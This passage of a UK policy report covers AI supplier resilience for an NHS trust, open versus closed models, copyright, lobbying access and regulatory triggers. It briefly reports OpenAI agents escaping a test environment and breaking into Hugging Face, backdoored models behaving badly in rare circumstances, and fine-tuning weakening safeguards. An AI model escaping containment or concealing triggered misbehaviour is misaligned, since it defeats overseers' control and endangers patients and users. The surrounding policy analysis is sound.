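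| Self-hosted foreign open model | The trust, or a company that rents it the chips | Anyone can test the weights, but usually not the training data | The trust, by installing a new version or adding its own safeguards | £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent the hardware for a frontier model |
| UK-built model | The British developer if it runs the model; the trust if it has the weights and the machine | Depends on the contract or licence | The developer, or the trust if it has the weights | No price for a comparable general model |

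#### What the trust would pay

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens a customer sends and $40 per million the model produces. If the trust's staff made 10,000 requests a day, each with 3,000 tokens of notes and a 500-token answer, a 30-day month would cost $13,200, or about £10,000.

The self-hosting figure comes from RUSI's September commentary and covers eight Nvidia B300 chips or their equivalent, which the think tank estimates Kimi K3 needs. The trust would pay the same rent however many requests staff made, so self-hosting would match Fable's price only at about 31,000 to 34,000 requests a day, if the machine could handle demand at busy times. Four trusts of this size could share one machine for about £8,000 each a month. They would also need engineers to maintain it, and a second machine if they could not tolerate breakdowns.

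The hardware would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, which is less than nine months' rent, before electricity and staff. But a trust that bought it would be committed to chips that might soon look slow and expensive to run. The trust may not need a frontier model to summarise notes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to run on a single high-end chip, though the trust would have to test whether a model of that size was accurate enough for its patients.

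#### What the trust would gain

A second contract protects the trust well against one company's breakdowns, price rises or bankruptcy, but less well against events that affect both companies. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a given supplier fails for its own reasons, and a 5 per cent chance that a government order stops every American supplier. A trust with one American supplier would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing its service. Adding a second American supplier would reduce this to just over 5 per cent, nearly all of it from the government order. This is why the second supplier should come from another country or use open weights.

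Self-hosting also gives the trust more control over patients' data. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A trust that ran its own model could keep the notes on its own network and decide when to change versions. But it would also have to find and fix faults itself, which a small hospital may do less well than Anthropic.

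A trust that rented an open model from a hosting company would avoid that work and could still change hosts, though it would have to check the new host's security and reconnect its systems.

British developers often start from foreign weights, so a British-built model may be less independent than it sounds. Researchers in London built Foresight, a model for predicting patients' future health, on Meta's Llama 2. They trained it inside a secure NHS system on de-identified records covering about 57 million people in England. The project shows that open weights can let British researchers build something for the NHS without sending its data abroad. But keeping data in the country does not settle whether researchers should use it. NHS England paused the work in 2025 after doctors' representatives objected that nobody had properly consulted them about the use of the records.

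### Does this only change whom Britain depends on?

One objection is that open models replace dependence on American developers with dependence on Chinese ones, while still relying on American chips. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. RUSI's estimate assumes Nvidia hardware, and the two main public supercomputers use chips from Nvidia and Intel. A trust that switched from Anthropic to Kimi K3 could therefore depend on both China and the US, instead of the US alone.

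The objection is right that Britain would still depend on other countries for new models and new chips. British users would need a foreign developer to publish better weights, and if the United States restricted chip exports, Britain would struggle to expand its data centres. Investments in companies such as Fractile could eventually reduce dependence on foreign chips, but Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a British design would probably still be made in a foreign factory.

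But relying on a supplier for the next version of a model is less dangerous than relying on it for today's service. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 on the day it received the directive. If Moonshot closed tomorrow, a hospital running K3 on its own chips would have months or years to find a replacement. A hospital that rents its chips from an American cloud company is much less secure, because the US government could tell that company to stop serving it. That hospital is protected only if it can move the weights to another host quickly.

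Having its own copy of a Chinese model would not protect the trust if the developer had trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, and nobody can yet reliably find such behaviour by examining the weights. The trust could keep the model off the internet to stop it from sending patients' notes elsewhere, but the model could still summarise them wrongly. British users can also choose open models from other countries, such as the two that OpenAI published in 2025. More may come from the United States, because the government review planned there will apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

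How much protection an open model gives depends on the work. A model several months behind the frontier can probably still draft a hospital letter, but it is less useful to a team defending the electricity grid against attackers who have a newer model. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which introduces a white paper, warns that withdrawn American models could leave Britain less able to protect its critical infrastructure, though it also calls sovereign control "a complex problem". For the team defending the grid, negotiating reliable access to the best closed models is probably worth more than any open model now available.

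A hospital could keep using its closed model and maintain a small open model on its own machine, tested on the same tasks and ready to take over the most important ones. This would be cheaper than replacing the closed model, but the machine would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong. A hospital that instead waited until it lost access to the closed model before downloading an open one would have to test it in a hurry, and might find that other hospitals had already rented the available chips.

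## Do small and open-source developers get a hearing in consultations?

Officials have held meetings to hear from small and open-source developers, and ministers have repeated some of the developers' arguments in official replies. Decisions that changed because of what the developers said are much harder to find. Three exercises produced enough published material to check: the consultation on the 2023 AI white paper, a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, and the consultation on copyright.

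### The white paper and legal responsibility

The white paper gave existing regulators principles to apply but made no regulator responsible for foundation models. Its consultation ran for 12 weeks from 29 March 2023 and included 33 questions. One was about the problems that large language models and open-source models would cause for regulators trying to decide who was legally responsible for what an AI system did. Another was about whether measuring compute could help to govern foundation models.

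The government published its reply, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in February 2024. Officials had received 409 written submissions, or 359 after they removed duplicates, blanks and spam. Businesses, trade unions and trade associations sent the majority, followed by individuals and then by universities, research groups and think tanks. This grouping puts start-ups in the same category as Microsoft, so it does not show how many small developers replied.

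Officials also met 364 people, 278 of them at 19 roundtables. One roundtable was for small businesses and another was for the open-source community. OpenUK was among the bodies that helped organise the programme.

At the industry meetings, participants warned that small businesses and open-source developers could face a heavy compliance burden. Some wanted the law to place responsibility on those who build a model, not those who use it. Others replied that this would severely limit open-source work, because someone who publishes code cannot foresee everything other people will do with it. Some participants thought licensing foundation models might encourage responsible development, while others thought it might leave the market to a few established companies. As a compromise, a few suggested a licence allowing open access to only some parts of a system's code.

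The written answers were just as divided. Half of those who answered the question on compute thought it was an inadequate basis for rules, and many expected any threshold to go out of date quickly. Nearly half thought compute could be useful alongside other measures. Similar numbers raised the dangers and the benefits of open source, but it is unclear how many, because DSIT wrote "some" in its main summary (which it defined as between a tenth and a fifth of respondents) and "a few" in an annex (meaning fewer than that).

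DSIT addressed several of these points in its reply. It said it would consider how any rules for open-source systems would affect competition and innovation, but it also wanted every powerful and potentially dangerous system to undergo a thorough risk assessment before release. It accepted that compute was an imperfect measure and preferred to base duties on what a model can do, using compute together with benchmark results only where controls had to be in place before that was known. It also aimed its possible new duties at the few organisations building the most capable systems, which would have spared nearly every small developer.

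Open-source developers could reasonably see that as a success, but they may not have caused it. A government worried about growth would probably have chosen a narrow target anyway, and the duties never became law. The AI and Digital Hub, a pilot service through which four regulators gave innovators joint advice, was a clearer practical result for small companies. Respondents had asked for simple applications and less paperwork, and DSIT said their answers had helped to shape the service.

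In her foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the government's approach. She also claimed the support of Britain's "budding AI start-up scene", but named no start-ups.

### What the Lords asked for

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models in the same month (House of Lords, 2024). The committee had taken evidence from 41 experts, held roundtables with small businesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions, according to Holyrood's *The puzzle of generative AI policymaking*. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which develops open models, gave evidence at the first session alongside Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

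Brooks told peers that weak competition policy had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers", and that Britain risked repeating the mistake. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said open-source software had helped Google compete with Microsoft. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a company Mozilla set up to work on open AI, said open models created a "virtuous circle" by letting more people experiment.

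Microsoft and Google said they generally supported open technology but thought the most powerful language models needed more safeguards before open release. Hogarth pointed out that there were fewer ways to recall and repair a harmful open model. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, did not want the rules to exempt open models. OpenUK asked for more careful distinctions between kinds of openness, comparing them to cars and lorries, which are both vehicles but need different rules.

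The committee concluded that Britain would benefit most from a mixture of open and closed models. It cited a government study that counted 3,170 AI companies in the country, about 88 per cent of them small or very small. Only a small proportion were likely to be building language models, but many more might use them.

#### The warning about regulatory capture

The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", and described a less deliberate route to it than lobbying. Officials who lack technical knowledge come to depend on a small group of private experts, and may then write rules that suit those experts' employers. A licensing system, for example, might look like a safety measure while keeping new competitors out.

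Most of the committee's evidence consisted of warnings, not examples of rules that companies had already shaped in their favour. Some witnesses also had a commercial interest. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which warned against a "government-protected cartel", invests in AI companies that strict rules might hold back. The committee also noted that large companies were organising on both sides of the debate over open models. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promotes open development. Small developers who rely on such groups to argue for open models are therefore relying on some of the world's largest companies.

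There was firmer evidence that the government had narrowed its sources of advice. In 2023 it closed the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Council, an expert group it had set up in 2019. That year it also set up an advisory board for its AI taskforce, with members from AI research and national security.

#### The replies

Donelan (2024) answered the committee in April. Stowell (2024), the Conservative peer who chaired it, replied on 2 May that she was disappointed by the lack of a public commitment on regulatory capture. She added that protection against it had to go beyond declaring interests. Donelan (2024) replied again on 16 May.

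| What the committee wanted | What the government replied |
|---|---|
| Make competition an explicit aim of AI policy | It cited the CMA's forthcoming powers, and later said that competition was already a core aim of its wider plan for digital regulation |
| Avoid rules that stifle low-risk open developers | It agreed, and promised to avoid or minimise harm to valuable open-source work |
| Keep competition in foundation models under close review with the CMA | It would continue to work closely with the CMA |
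| Guard against capture by measuring how new policies affect competition, inviting outside criticism, training officials and consulting on proposed standards | It made no commitment to these safeguards, but said that it had brought technical experts into government |
| Tell the public how people in senior AI posts manage conflicts of interest, with a statement within six months of appointment | It said that researchers at the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, had to declare conflicts, but did not promise a public statement |

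Ministers therefore agreed most readily to protect open developers from harmful rules when no such rules existed. They avoided the proposals that would have changed how officials worked. Hiring experts makes the state less dependent on companies for technical advice. But Donelan also said the institute's team had experience from leading AI companies, so hiring them would not necessarily bring in people who disagreed with the industry.

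In her second letter, Donelan said officials were consulting OpenUK, Mozilla and GitHub from the open-source community. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, can explain what open-source developers need, but its owner, Microsoft, also has a large stake in closed models.

When peers debated the report in November 2024, Labour was in office, and its science minister, Lord Vallance, promised an "extensive consultation" as part of an AI bill (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). The government never introduced the bill, so small developers lost the most direct chance they had been offered to influence binding rules on frontier models.

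### The copyright consultation

Starmer's government consulted on four options for copyright from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It wanted to give developers easier access to training material, and to give rights holders more control over their work and a better chance of being paid for it.

| Option | What it would do | Support by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave copyright law as it is | 7% |
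| 1 | Strengthen copyright, with licences required in all cases | A majority |
| 2 | Let developers copy works for data mining, including AI training, without permission | 0.5% |
| 3 | Create the same exception, but let rights holders opt out, and require more transparency | 3% |

Osborne Clarke took these percentages from DSIT's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a progress statement that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish. Respondents rejected the government's preferred option, the opt-out, by a wide margin. When officials later included the preferences of people who had replied by e-mail, support for leaving the law unchanged rose to 10 per cent.

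The UK government published the full analysis in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026. Officials had received 11,520 responses, about 32 times as many as the white paper had drawn. Most came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many copied or built on template letters that organisations had distributed. Officials read each response and counted it separately.

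The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many businesses each option would help. A trade body representing hundreds of start-ups counted as one response, as did an illustrator who signed a template letter. Using a template doesn't make the illustrator's objection less real, but the creative sector was much better at getting its people to respond, and small AI developers had no comparable effort.

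The government dropped its preference for the opt-out and did not choose a replacement. It cited the strength of the objections, gaps in the evidence, and court cases and new rules abroad. The 2025 Act had required an economic assessment, but the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) only illustrates the likely costs and benefits. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that people on all sides wanted legal certainty. The existing law stays in place for now. Ministers plan to work with industry on voluntary good practice for disclosing training data, and do not intend to intervene in the licensing market.

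#### Why the present law is harder on small developers

Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, but a company that trains its model in America can still sell it in Britain. The large AI companies told the government that they train their foundation models outside Britain, usually in the United States, where they argue that training is "fair use" and needs no permission. American courts have not settled this, and more than 70 copyright cases involving AI have reportedly begun there.

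Small British developers have less choice than large ones about which country's copyright law applies to their training. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said that many of them adapt existing models for particular tasks. If a four-person firm in Bristol fine-tunes an open-weight model on engineering manuals, it copies the manuals in Britain and so needs a licence from their publishers unless an exception applies. The company that trained the original model may have copied millions of books in another country without asking permission. The government accepted that large developers can take advantage of foreign law more easily, because a small firm may not be able to afford the legal research.

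techUK, a trade association for technology companies, reported that its smaller members struggled to get data at scale. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, said that uncertainty about the terms for using datasets could be especially hard on the three-quarters of its members that are small or medium-sized.

Open developers have extra difficulties with training data licences, which may limit what people can do with the finished model or require reports on its use. A closed developer can enforce such terms through its interface, but an open developer cannot once others have the weights. Payment based on how much a model is used would be hard to arrange for the same reason. A free licence also has to let people use the weights for any purpose.

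Developers that also publish their training data need further permission to do so. Even under the government's opt-out plan, the exception would have covered copying works but not giving the public access to them. Some dataset makers get around this requirement by publishing links to the works instead, though the links stop working when a site removes the originals.

Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company that publishes the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion. In November 2025 the High Court held that a model could in principle be an "infringing copy" even if it was trained abroad, but that Stable Diffusion was not one, because there was no evidence that it contained Getty's pictures. The judgment was under appeal when the government reported in March. If another model had memorised protected works, someone who knowingly brought its weights into Britain or used them in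 a business could be liable. This risk is greater for open models, because the developer of a closed model can keep the weights on servers abroad and send only the outputs to British customers.

#### Who bears the burden of disclosure?

Most respondents wanted developers to disclose where their training material came from. The creative industries asked for binding rules, while technology companies preferred high-level commitments led by industry.

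A developer like the Allen Institute, which already publishes its data, would have little more to do under a disclosure rule. Such a rule might even help it, because developers that publish their data are currently more exposed to lawsuits than those that keep it secret, even if both used the same works. Rights holders can search a published dataset for their work. EleutherAI's dataset the Pile, for instance, included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and claimants in several American cases have cited its use.

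The Bristol firm could list its engineering manuals, but it could not say what the original model was trained on unless that model's developer had published this. A duty to disclose everything would require the firm to provide facts it does not have, and might lead it to choose a model from a developer that could supply them. That could favour fully open models, but not the many open-weight models whose developers keep their training data secret.

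#### The rights holders' case

Rights holders hold that anyone who wants to copy a work should ask first. UK Music, which represents the British music industry, said that consent must be "obtained, never assumed". Developers have built valuable products from other people's work, often without paying, and those products can now compete with the work's creators. For example, a composer may lose commissions to a music generator trained partly on their songs.

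Rights holders argue that the law already works when developers are willing to pay. Getty said it pays out a share of its licence fees for every item it licenses for AI. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39 per cent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. Rights holders say a new copyright exception would destroy this emerging market, because few developers would pay for material they could use for free. The Society of Authors said the proposals were already damaging the market by creating uncertainty.

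An opt-out would make authors and artists responsible for protecting their own work. A photographer might have thousands of pictures online, many of them on other people's websites. She would need a way to mark every copy, and might still not know whether a developer had ignored her wishes. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that opting out would be impossible for large volumes of work. Many individuals sent a template letter arguing that small creators would suffer most, because they were the least likely to opt out and the most vulnerable to competition from AI. Rights holders wanted compulsory disclosure because they cannot enforce a right if they do not know that someone has infringed it. Some also wanted British copyright law to cover models trained overseas.

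Models sometimes memorise parts of the works they are trained on, although technology companies answer that a model learns patterns from works and does not store them like a database. The Publishers Association pointed to evidence that a model had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word, and a Munich court treated song lyrics in a model's answers as evidence that it had memorised them.

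Both sides of the dispute include small businesses. About 98 per cent of publishing businesses are small or medium-sized, and many creators work alone. A start-up's lack of money does not entitle it to use an illustrator's drawings for free, but it cannot realistically negotiate separately with millions of people. The Creators' Rights Alliance acknowledged that the payments individuals receive tend to be very small.

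An Indian government paper published in December 2025 proposed a single compulsory licence covering all works that a developer could lawfully access, with a public agency collecting the fees. Small developers would not have to negotiate licences, and creators would be more likely to be paid, but creators would lose the right to refuse the use of their work.

#### Is it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain?

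At Labour's 2026 conference, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain because of copyright. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he used this to argue that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, and said he would not bring in a bill "for the sake of doing a bill".

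Taken literally, the claim is wrong. No British law forbids training a frontier model. Copyright law restricts copying protected works without permission, and a developer can avoid infringement by using:

- its own material;
- works for which it has a licence;
- works whose copyright has expired.

There is also an exception for data mining in non-commercial research, but it would not help a company training a model to sell. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position and was really describing how difficult and expensive it is to get rights to such large datasets. A developer that used unlicensed works would risk a lawsuit from their owners but would probably not be committing a crime.

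Narayan was closer to the truth about how companies usually train these models. They collect billions of items from the web, many of them protected by copyright, and copy them several times while preparing the data. A company that did this in Britain for commercial purposes without licences would probably infringe copyright at the first download, but no British court has decided the point. Getty claimed that Stability AI had copied its pictures during training, but dropped the claim because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

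His reference to the transformer, the design behind most language models, doesn't matter legally, because copyright law concerns what a developer copies, whatever the model's design.

Copyright would also be a poor substitute for a law on dangerous AI. A company with enough money could license the data and train any model it liked in Britain, while one with less could train abroad and offer the model to British customers. Copyright would most hinder small British developers that can do neither, and they are very unlikely to build superintelligence.

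### Who gets to see ministers?

Besides responding to consultations, developers can influence policy by speaking to ministers, attending summits, giving evidence to Parliament or employing people who know how government works. Large companies can afford to do all of these regularly.

The guest list for the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 included Hugging Face, Mistral and Stability AI, all known for open models, as well as Meta. But more than 100 organisations and individuals, among them trade unions and digital rights groups, complained in an open letter that large technology companies dominated the closed-door event and that small businesses and artists were being squeezed out. The guest list does not settle that complaint, because a company can attend a summit without helping to set its agenda.

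Records of ministers' meetings have a similar limitation. The Guardian reported in May 2025 that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had met people in or close to the technology sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70 per cent more often than Donelan. That supports the charge that the industry had good access to him, though meeting the industry was part of his job. The total does not distinguish start-ups from large companies such as Google, or show what anyone asked for. Officials held 28 one-to-one meetings during the white paper consultation, but their published account does not say whom they met.

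#### The Commons session of October 2026

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from a narrower range of witnesses when it took evidence on AI safety on 13 October 2026. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, and AISI appeared last with senior officials.

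MPs had good reasons for this choice. The former employees had made serious allegations about the largest developers, and MPs wanted answers from those companies. Small open-source developers could not have told them what had happened inside OpenAI. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained afterwards of "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules they wanted, so the four companies had not all argued for the same thing.

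However, the same committee will recommend rules that could affect everyone else. Of the companies on the panel, only Meta was best known for publishing model weights, and a rule that Meta could easily afford to follow might be too expensive for a university team. The committee will issue separate calls for written evidence on particular questions instead of beginning with a single call. This could help small developers if one of those calls covers their concerns, since a short, specific question takes less time to answer. Otherwise, they will have to raise those concerns in an inquiry designed around other issues.

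#### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and later advised the prime minister on AI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious scientific research. In 2026 Anthropic appointed him to a senior international role, and he intended to remain chair of ARIA.

Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, objected in a letter to Narayan, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called Clifford's new post a global lobbying role and said that holding both jobs created "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing, and how it would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information through ARIA. She also asked whether some conflicts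 were too serious for Clifford to resolve by staying out of particular decisions.

Recusal can work when a conflict is limited. If Anthropic applied for a grant, Clifford could leave the meeting. But the chair of a research agency also hears about many projects before they become public, and some could help or threaten Anthropic even if the company isn't involved in them. A small developer might hesitate to describe its best idea to an agency whose chair worked for a much larger competitor, even if he behaved perfectly.

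Onwurah's letter does not allege that Clifford passed on information or influenced a decision in Anthropic's favour. ARIA does not regulate AI, so this is not regulatory capture. It is closer to the problem the Lords committee described two years earlier, when it warned that even the appearance of a conflict of interest could damage confidence. The committee was examining Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies before he took charge of the government's taskforce. He agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and peers found no suggestion that his investments had affected policy, but they still thought the public had been told too little. If ministers had accepted the committee's proposal for public statements in 2024 and applied it to people like Clifford, Onwurah might not have needed to ask some of her questions.

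### Must officials talk to the largest developers?

Ministers have a strong answer to complaints about access, which is that only a few companies build frontier models and those companies know things about the models that nobody else does. AISI needs their cooperation to test a model before release. Vallance told peers in 2024 that the voluntary system worked because large companies wanted to take part. The Lords committee itself supported closer links with industry, after Hogarth and the government's chief scientific adviser explained that the state needed outside expertise. If officials had avoided the large developers, they would have written worse rules and might have missed serious risks.

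The answer is convincing on testing, but it does not justify giving those companies a special say over competition or copyright. OpenAI is the right company to ask why its agents escaped from a test environment, but it has no special knowledge of how much a reporting duty would cost a six-person developer, and it might benefit if the cost were too high for that developer.

Large developers did not get everything they wanted in the three exercises. In the copyright consultation, many of them supported some form of exception, but the government dropped its own plan after the creative industries objected. This did them fairly little harm because they could still train models abroad. They may have gained more from the absence of the AI bill, which would have made their voluntary testing agreements legally binding. That fits regulatory capture, since companies can benefit from the absence of a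 rule as well as from a rule that keeps competitors out. It also fits the reasons ministers gave, such as alignment with the United States and fear of losing access to models. There is not enough evidence in the public record to tell which explanation is right.

Some of the committee's 2024 proposals would make it easier to tell whether small and open-source developers are heard. If officials published an estimate of how each new rule would affect competition and invited critics to challenge it, a small developer could see which assumptions worked against it and respond. Officials could still meet Anthropic or Google as often as needed. This would take time, and companies might say less if they expected officials to publish their arguments. Details about a model's weaknesses would therefore have to stay private, but a company's views on what rules its competitors should face do not need the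 same protection.

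## How could one set of rules cover both open and closed models?

Fixed costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a law made every developer commission a safety assessment for each model it released, at an invented price of £500,000. A firm with revenue of £2 million a year would spend 25 per cent of it on one assessment, while a firm with revenue of £10 billion would spend 0.005 per cent. If both released four models a year, the small firm would spend its entire revenue on assessments. It would probably stop releasing models or sell itself to a larger company, and the market would lose some of the diversity that the CMA wants.

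Ministers could spread the cost by charging firms a levy on revenue. At 0.005 per cent, the large firm would pay £500,000 and the small one £100, and a public body could use the money to test models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and civil society, says there is a strong case for exploring industry contributions to safety testing, which are normal in many other regulated sectors.

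Ministers could also exempt developers whose models pose little risk. An exemption depends on a trigger, which is the fact about a developer, a model or its use that brings a duty into force. Some triggers cover both open and closed models, while others miss one kind.

### Five triggers and four developers

One set of rules might have to cover four developers like these. A US laboratory sells access to one of the world's most capable models. A Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a model a few months behind. A British firm of twenty people fine-tunes those weights to draft tenancy agreements for letting agents. A university releases a small model so other researchers can study how it learns.

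A duty to test for dangerous abilities should apply to both laboratories, but to the firm and the university only if their own work makes a model more dangerous.

| Trigger | US laboratory selling access | Chinese laboratory publishing weights | British firm adapting the weights | University releasing a small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Catches it | May miss it if it trains efficiently | Misses it, unless the original training counts | Misses it |
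| Measured capability | Catches it | Catches it, perhaps only after release | Catches it, unless only added abilities count | Misses it, unless the model is dangerous in a narrow field |
| Developer's size | Catches it | Depends on its revenue and its owners | Misses it | May catch it because the university is large |
| Mode of release | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if it republishes the weights | Catches it |
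| Point of use | Mostly misses it and falls on its customers | Misses it | Catches it if the use is sensitive | Misses it |

#### Compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute before anyone tests it. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters the model uses at a time by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ and California's is 10²⁶. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so R1 also fell well below both thresholds, even though it performed close to OpenAI's best model on mathematics and coding.

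Newer open models are larger, but the same problem could recur. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the best open models in the world, uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. By this estimate, it would pass the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training, and California's only after about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained its earlier K2 on 15.5 trillion. K3.1 Pro might therefore count as a frontier model under the EU's rules but not California's, although the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, so its true training compute could be considerably higher.

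#### Capability

Measured capability is the criterion closest to the rule's purpose, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies. A short screening test could keep this affordable if only models that do well on it need the full assessment. Parliament or a regulator would still have to decide which results count as dangerous and who runs the screening test. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published before the committee's October hearing, listed a possible question on whether companies should decide for themselves when a model needs independent testing.

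The twenty-person firm is an awkward case because its model inherits every ability of the Chinese one. If the rule is based on the model alone, the firm has to pay for a frontier assessment of abilities it did not create. It would be fairer to assess only what the firm has added. But the firm still needs some checking, since *Beyond the Binary* cites a study in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. It seems reasonable to require a brief retest after fine-tuning.

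#### Size

A revenue threshold protects a twenty-person firm, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A laboratory that gives away its best model may earn little from it. Oxford and Cambridge each have an income of more than £1 billion a year, so a rule based only on size would cover a doctoral student's experiment there. Size is a better basis for deciding how much paperwork a developer should do than for deciding whether anyone should test its model.

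#### Mode of release

Publishing a model should not determine whether its developer is assessed, though it matters a great deal to what the developer then has to prove. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others. If publication alone triggered the £500,000 assessment, testing them all would cost £100 billion, most of it spent on models that could do nothing dangerous. The US laboratory would not be assessed at all.

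#### Point of use

Ministers have preferred this trigger. In a written answer in April 2026, Narayan said that regulation should apply at the point of use for the vast majority of AI systems. This works well for the tenancy firm, because the same consumer and housing law applies whichever model it chose. It doesn't help when someone uses a model to attack a hospital, because that person will ignore the rules for deployers. The laboratory and the host may be the only parties who could have prevented the attack.

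No single trigger sorts all four developers correctly. Combining three triggers comes much closer, provided the compute threshold is low enough to include efficient laboratories. Compute would determine which models are screened, capability would determine which models face the serious duties, and use would determine how products are governed.

### What the British proposals would do

#### A safety bill with its own regulator

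The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes an AI safety and security bill and a regulator separate from AISI to address gaps it found in the present system. The regime would define unacceptable harms, give the state access to models, and require independent checks of developers' safety claims. Developers would have to produce safety evidence before release and report incidents. The committee also wants controls on training and internal use, a power to stop deployment, clearer liability, and protection for whistleblowers. It treats irreversible release separately.

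Most of these measures suit both laboratories, because they concern what a developer does before anyone else has the model. The controls on internal use would also have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the power to stop deployment would work fully only against the US laboratory, because the most a regulator could do about the Chinese laboratory's model is order British hosts to stop selling access to it.

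The twenty-person firm's responsibilities depend on another of the committee's suggestions, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The government's voluntary cyber security code already counts a company that adapts a model as a developer. If the new duty used the same definition without qualification, the firm could be responsible for much the same range of harms as the laboratory whose weights it downloaded.

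One set of rules could cover both open and closed models by borrowing a duty from Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act requires manufacturers of workplace equipment to make it safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a manufacturer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not practicably have done more. A similar duty for AI developers would require more of a laboratory with thousands of staff than of a small firm. For open models, the rules would also need to specify that courts consider what was practicable when the developer decided to publish the weights, because after publication the developer can always say that monitoring is no longer practicable.

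#### Why the regulator would be separate from AISI

The Tony Blair Institute's paper also opposed making AISI a regulator, because it would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. It suggested separating advice from enforcement, as Britain does for health data, where the National Data Guardian, which is independent of the health department, gives advice and the ICO holds the enforcement powers.

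In the opinion article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe AISI as highly effective, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but point out that it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. A separate regulator could demand access when that goodwill ran out. However, developers would have a reason to be guarded with AISI if they knew its findings could lead to an order from the regulator. Separating the two bodies would preserve trust only if the law limited what AISI could pass to the regulator, and a strict limit would leave the regulator without the evidence it most needs.

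Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a private member's bill, described in his *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, that would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps and monitor wider risks. The bill would also put principles such as safety and transparency into law. The Authority would help when a product falls between two regulators' remits, but it is less suited to testing a frontier model, which needs specialists and access to unreleased systems.

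#### Duties along the supply chain

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) begins with harm to individuals, such as workers whom software wrongly flags for discipline. The committee of MPs and peers concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers are often weaker and know less about the model. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

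Its bill would divide AI systems by risk. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, systems used to plan social events or do simple administrative work would face light requirements, while those posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Everyone in a high-risk system's supply chain would have to carry out due diligence suited to their role, meaning checks to find and reduce harm. Deployers would have to tell people when a system that significantly affects them uses AI and explain its purpose. A new regulator could take systems off the market.

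Under this plan, the twenty-person firm's duties would depend on its product. Drafting a tenancy agreement might count as simple administration. If the firm added a feature that scored prospective tenants, the product would probably move into the high-risk group and need approval, even though the underlying model was the same. The university would have little to do unless somebody used its model in a high-risk system. The US laboratory would have to give its customers the information they needed for their own checks.

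The plan is much harder to apply to the Chinese laboratory, because the British firm has no contract under which to demand information and the licence may disclaim all responsibility. The MIT licence on DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, provides the model "as is" and disclaims all warranties and liability. This is the most complete form of the risk transfer that the committee objects to.

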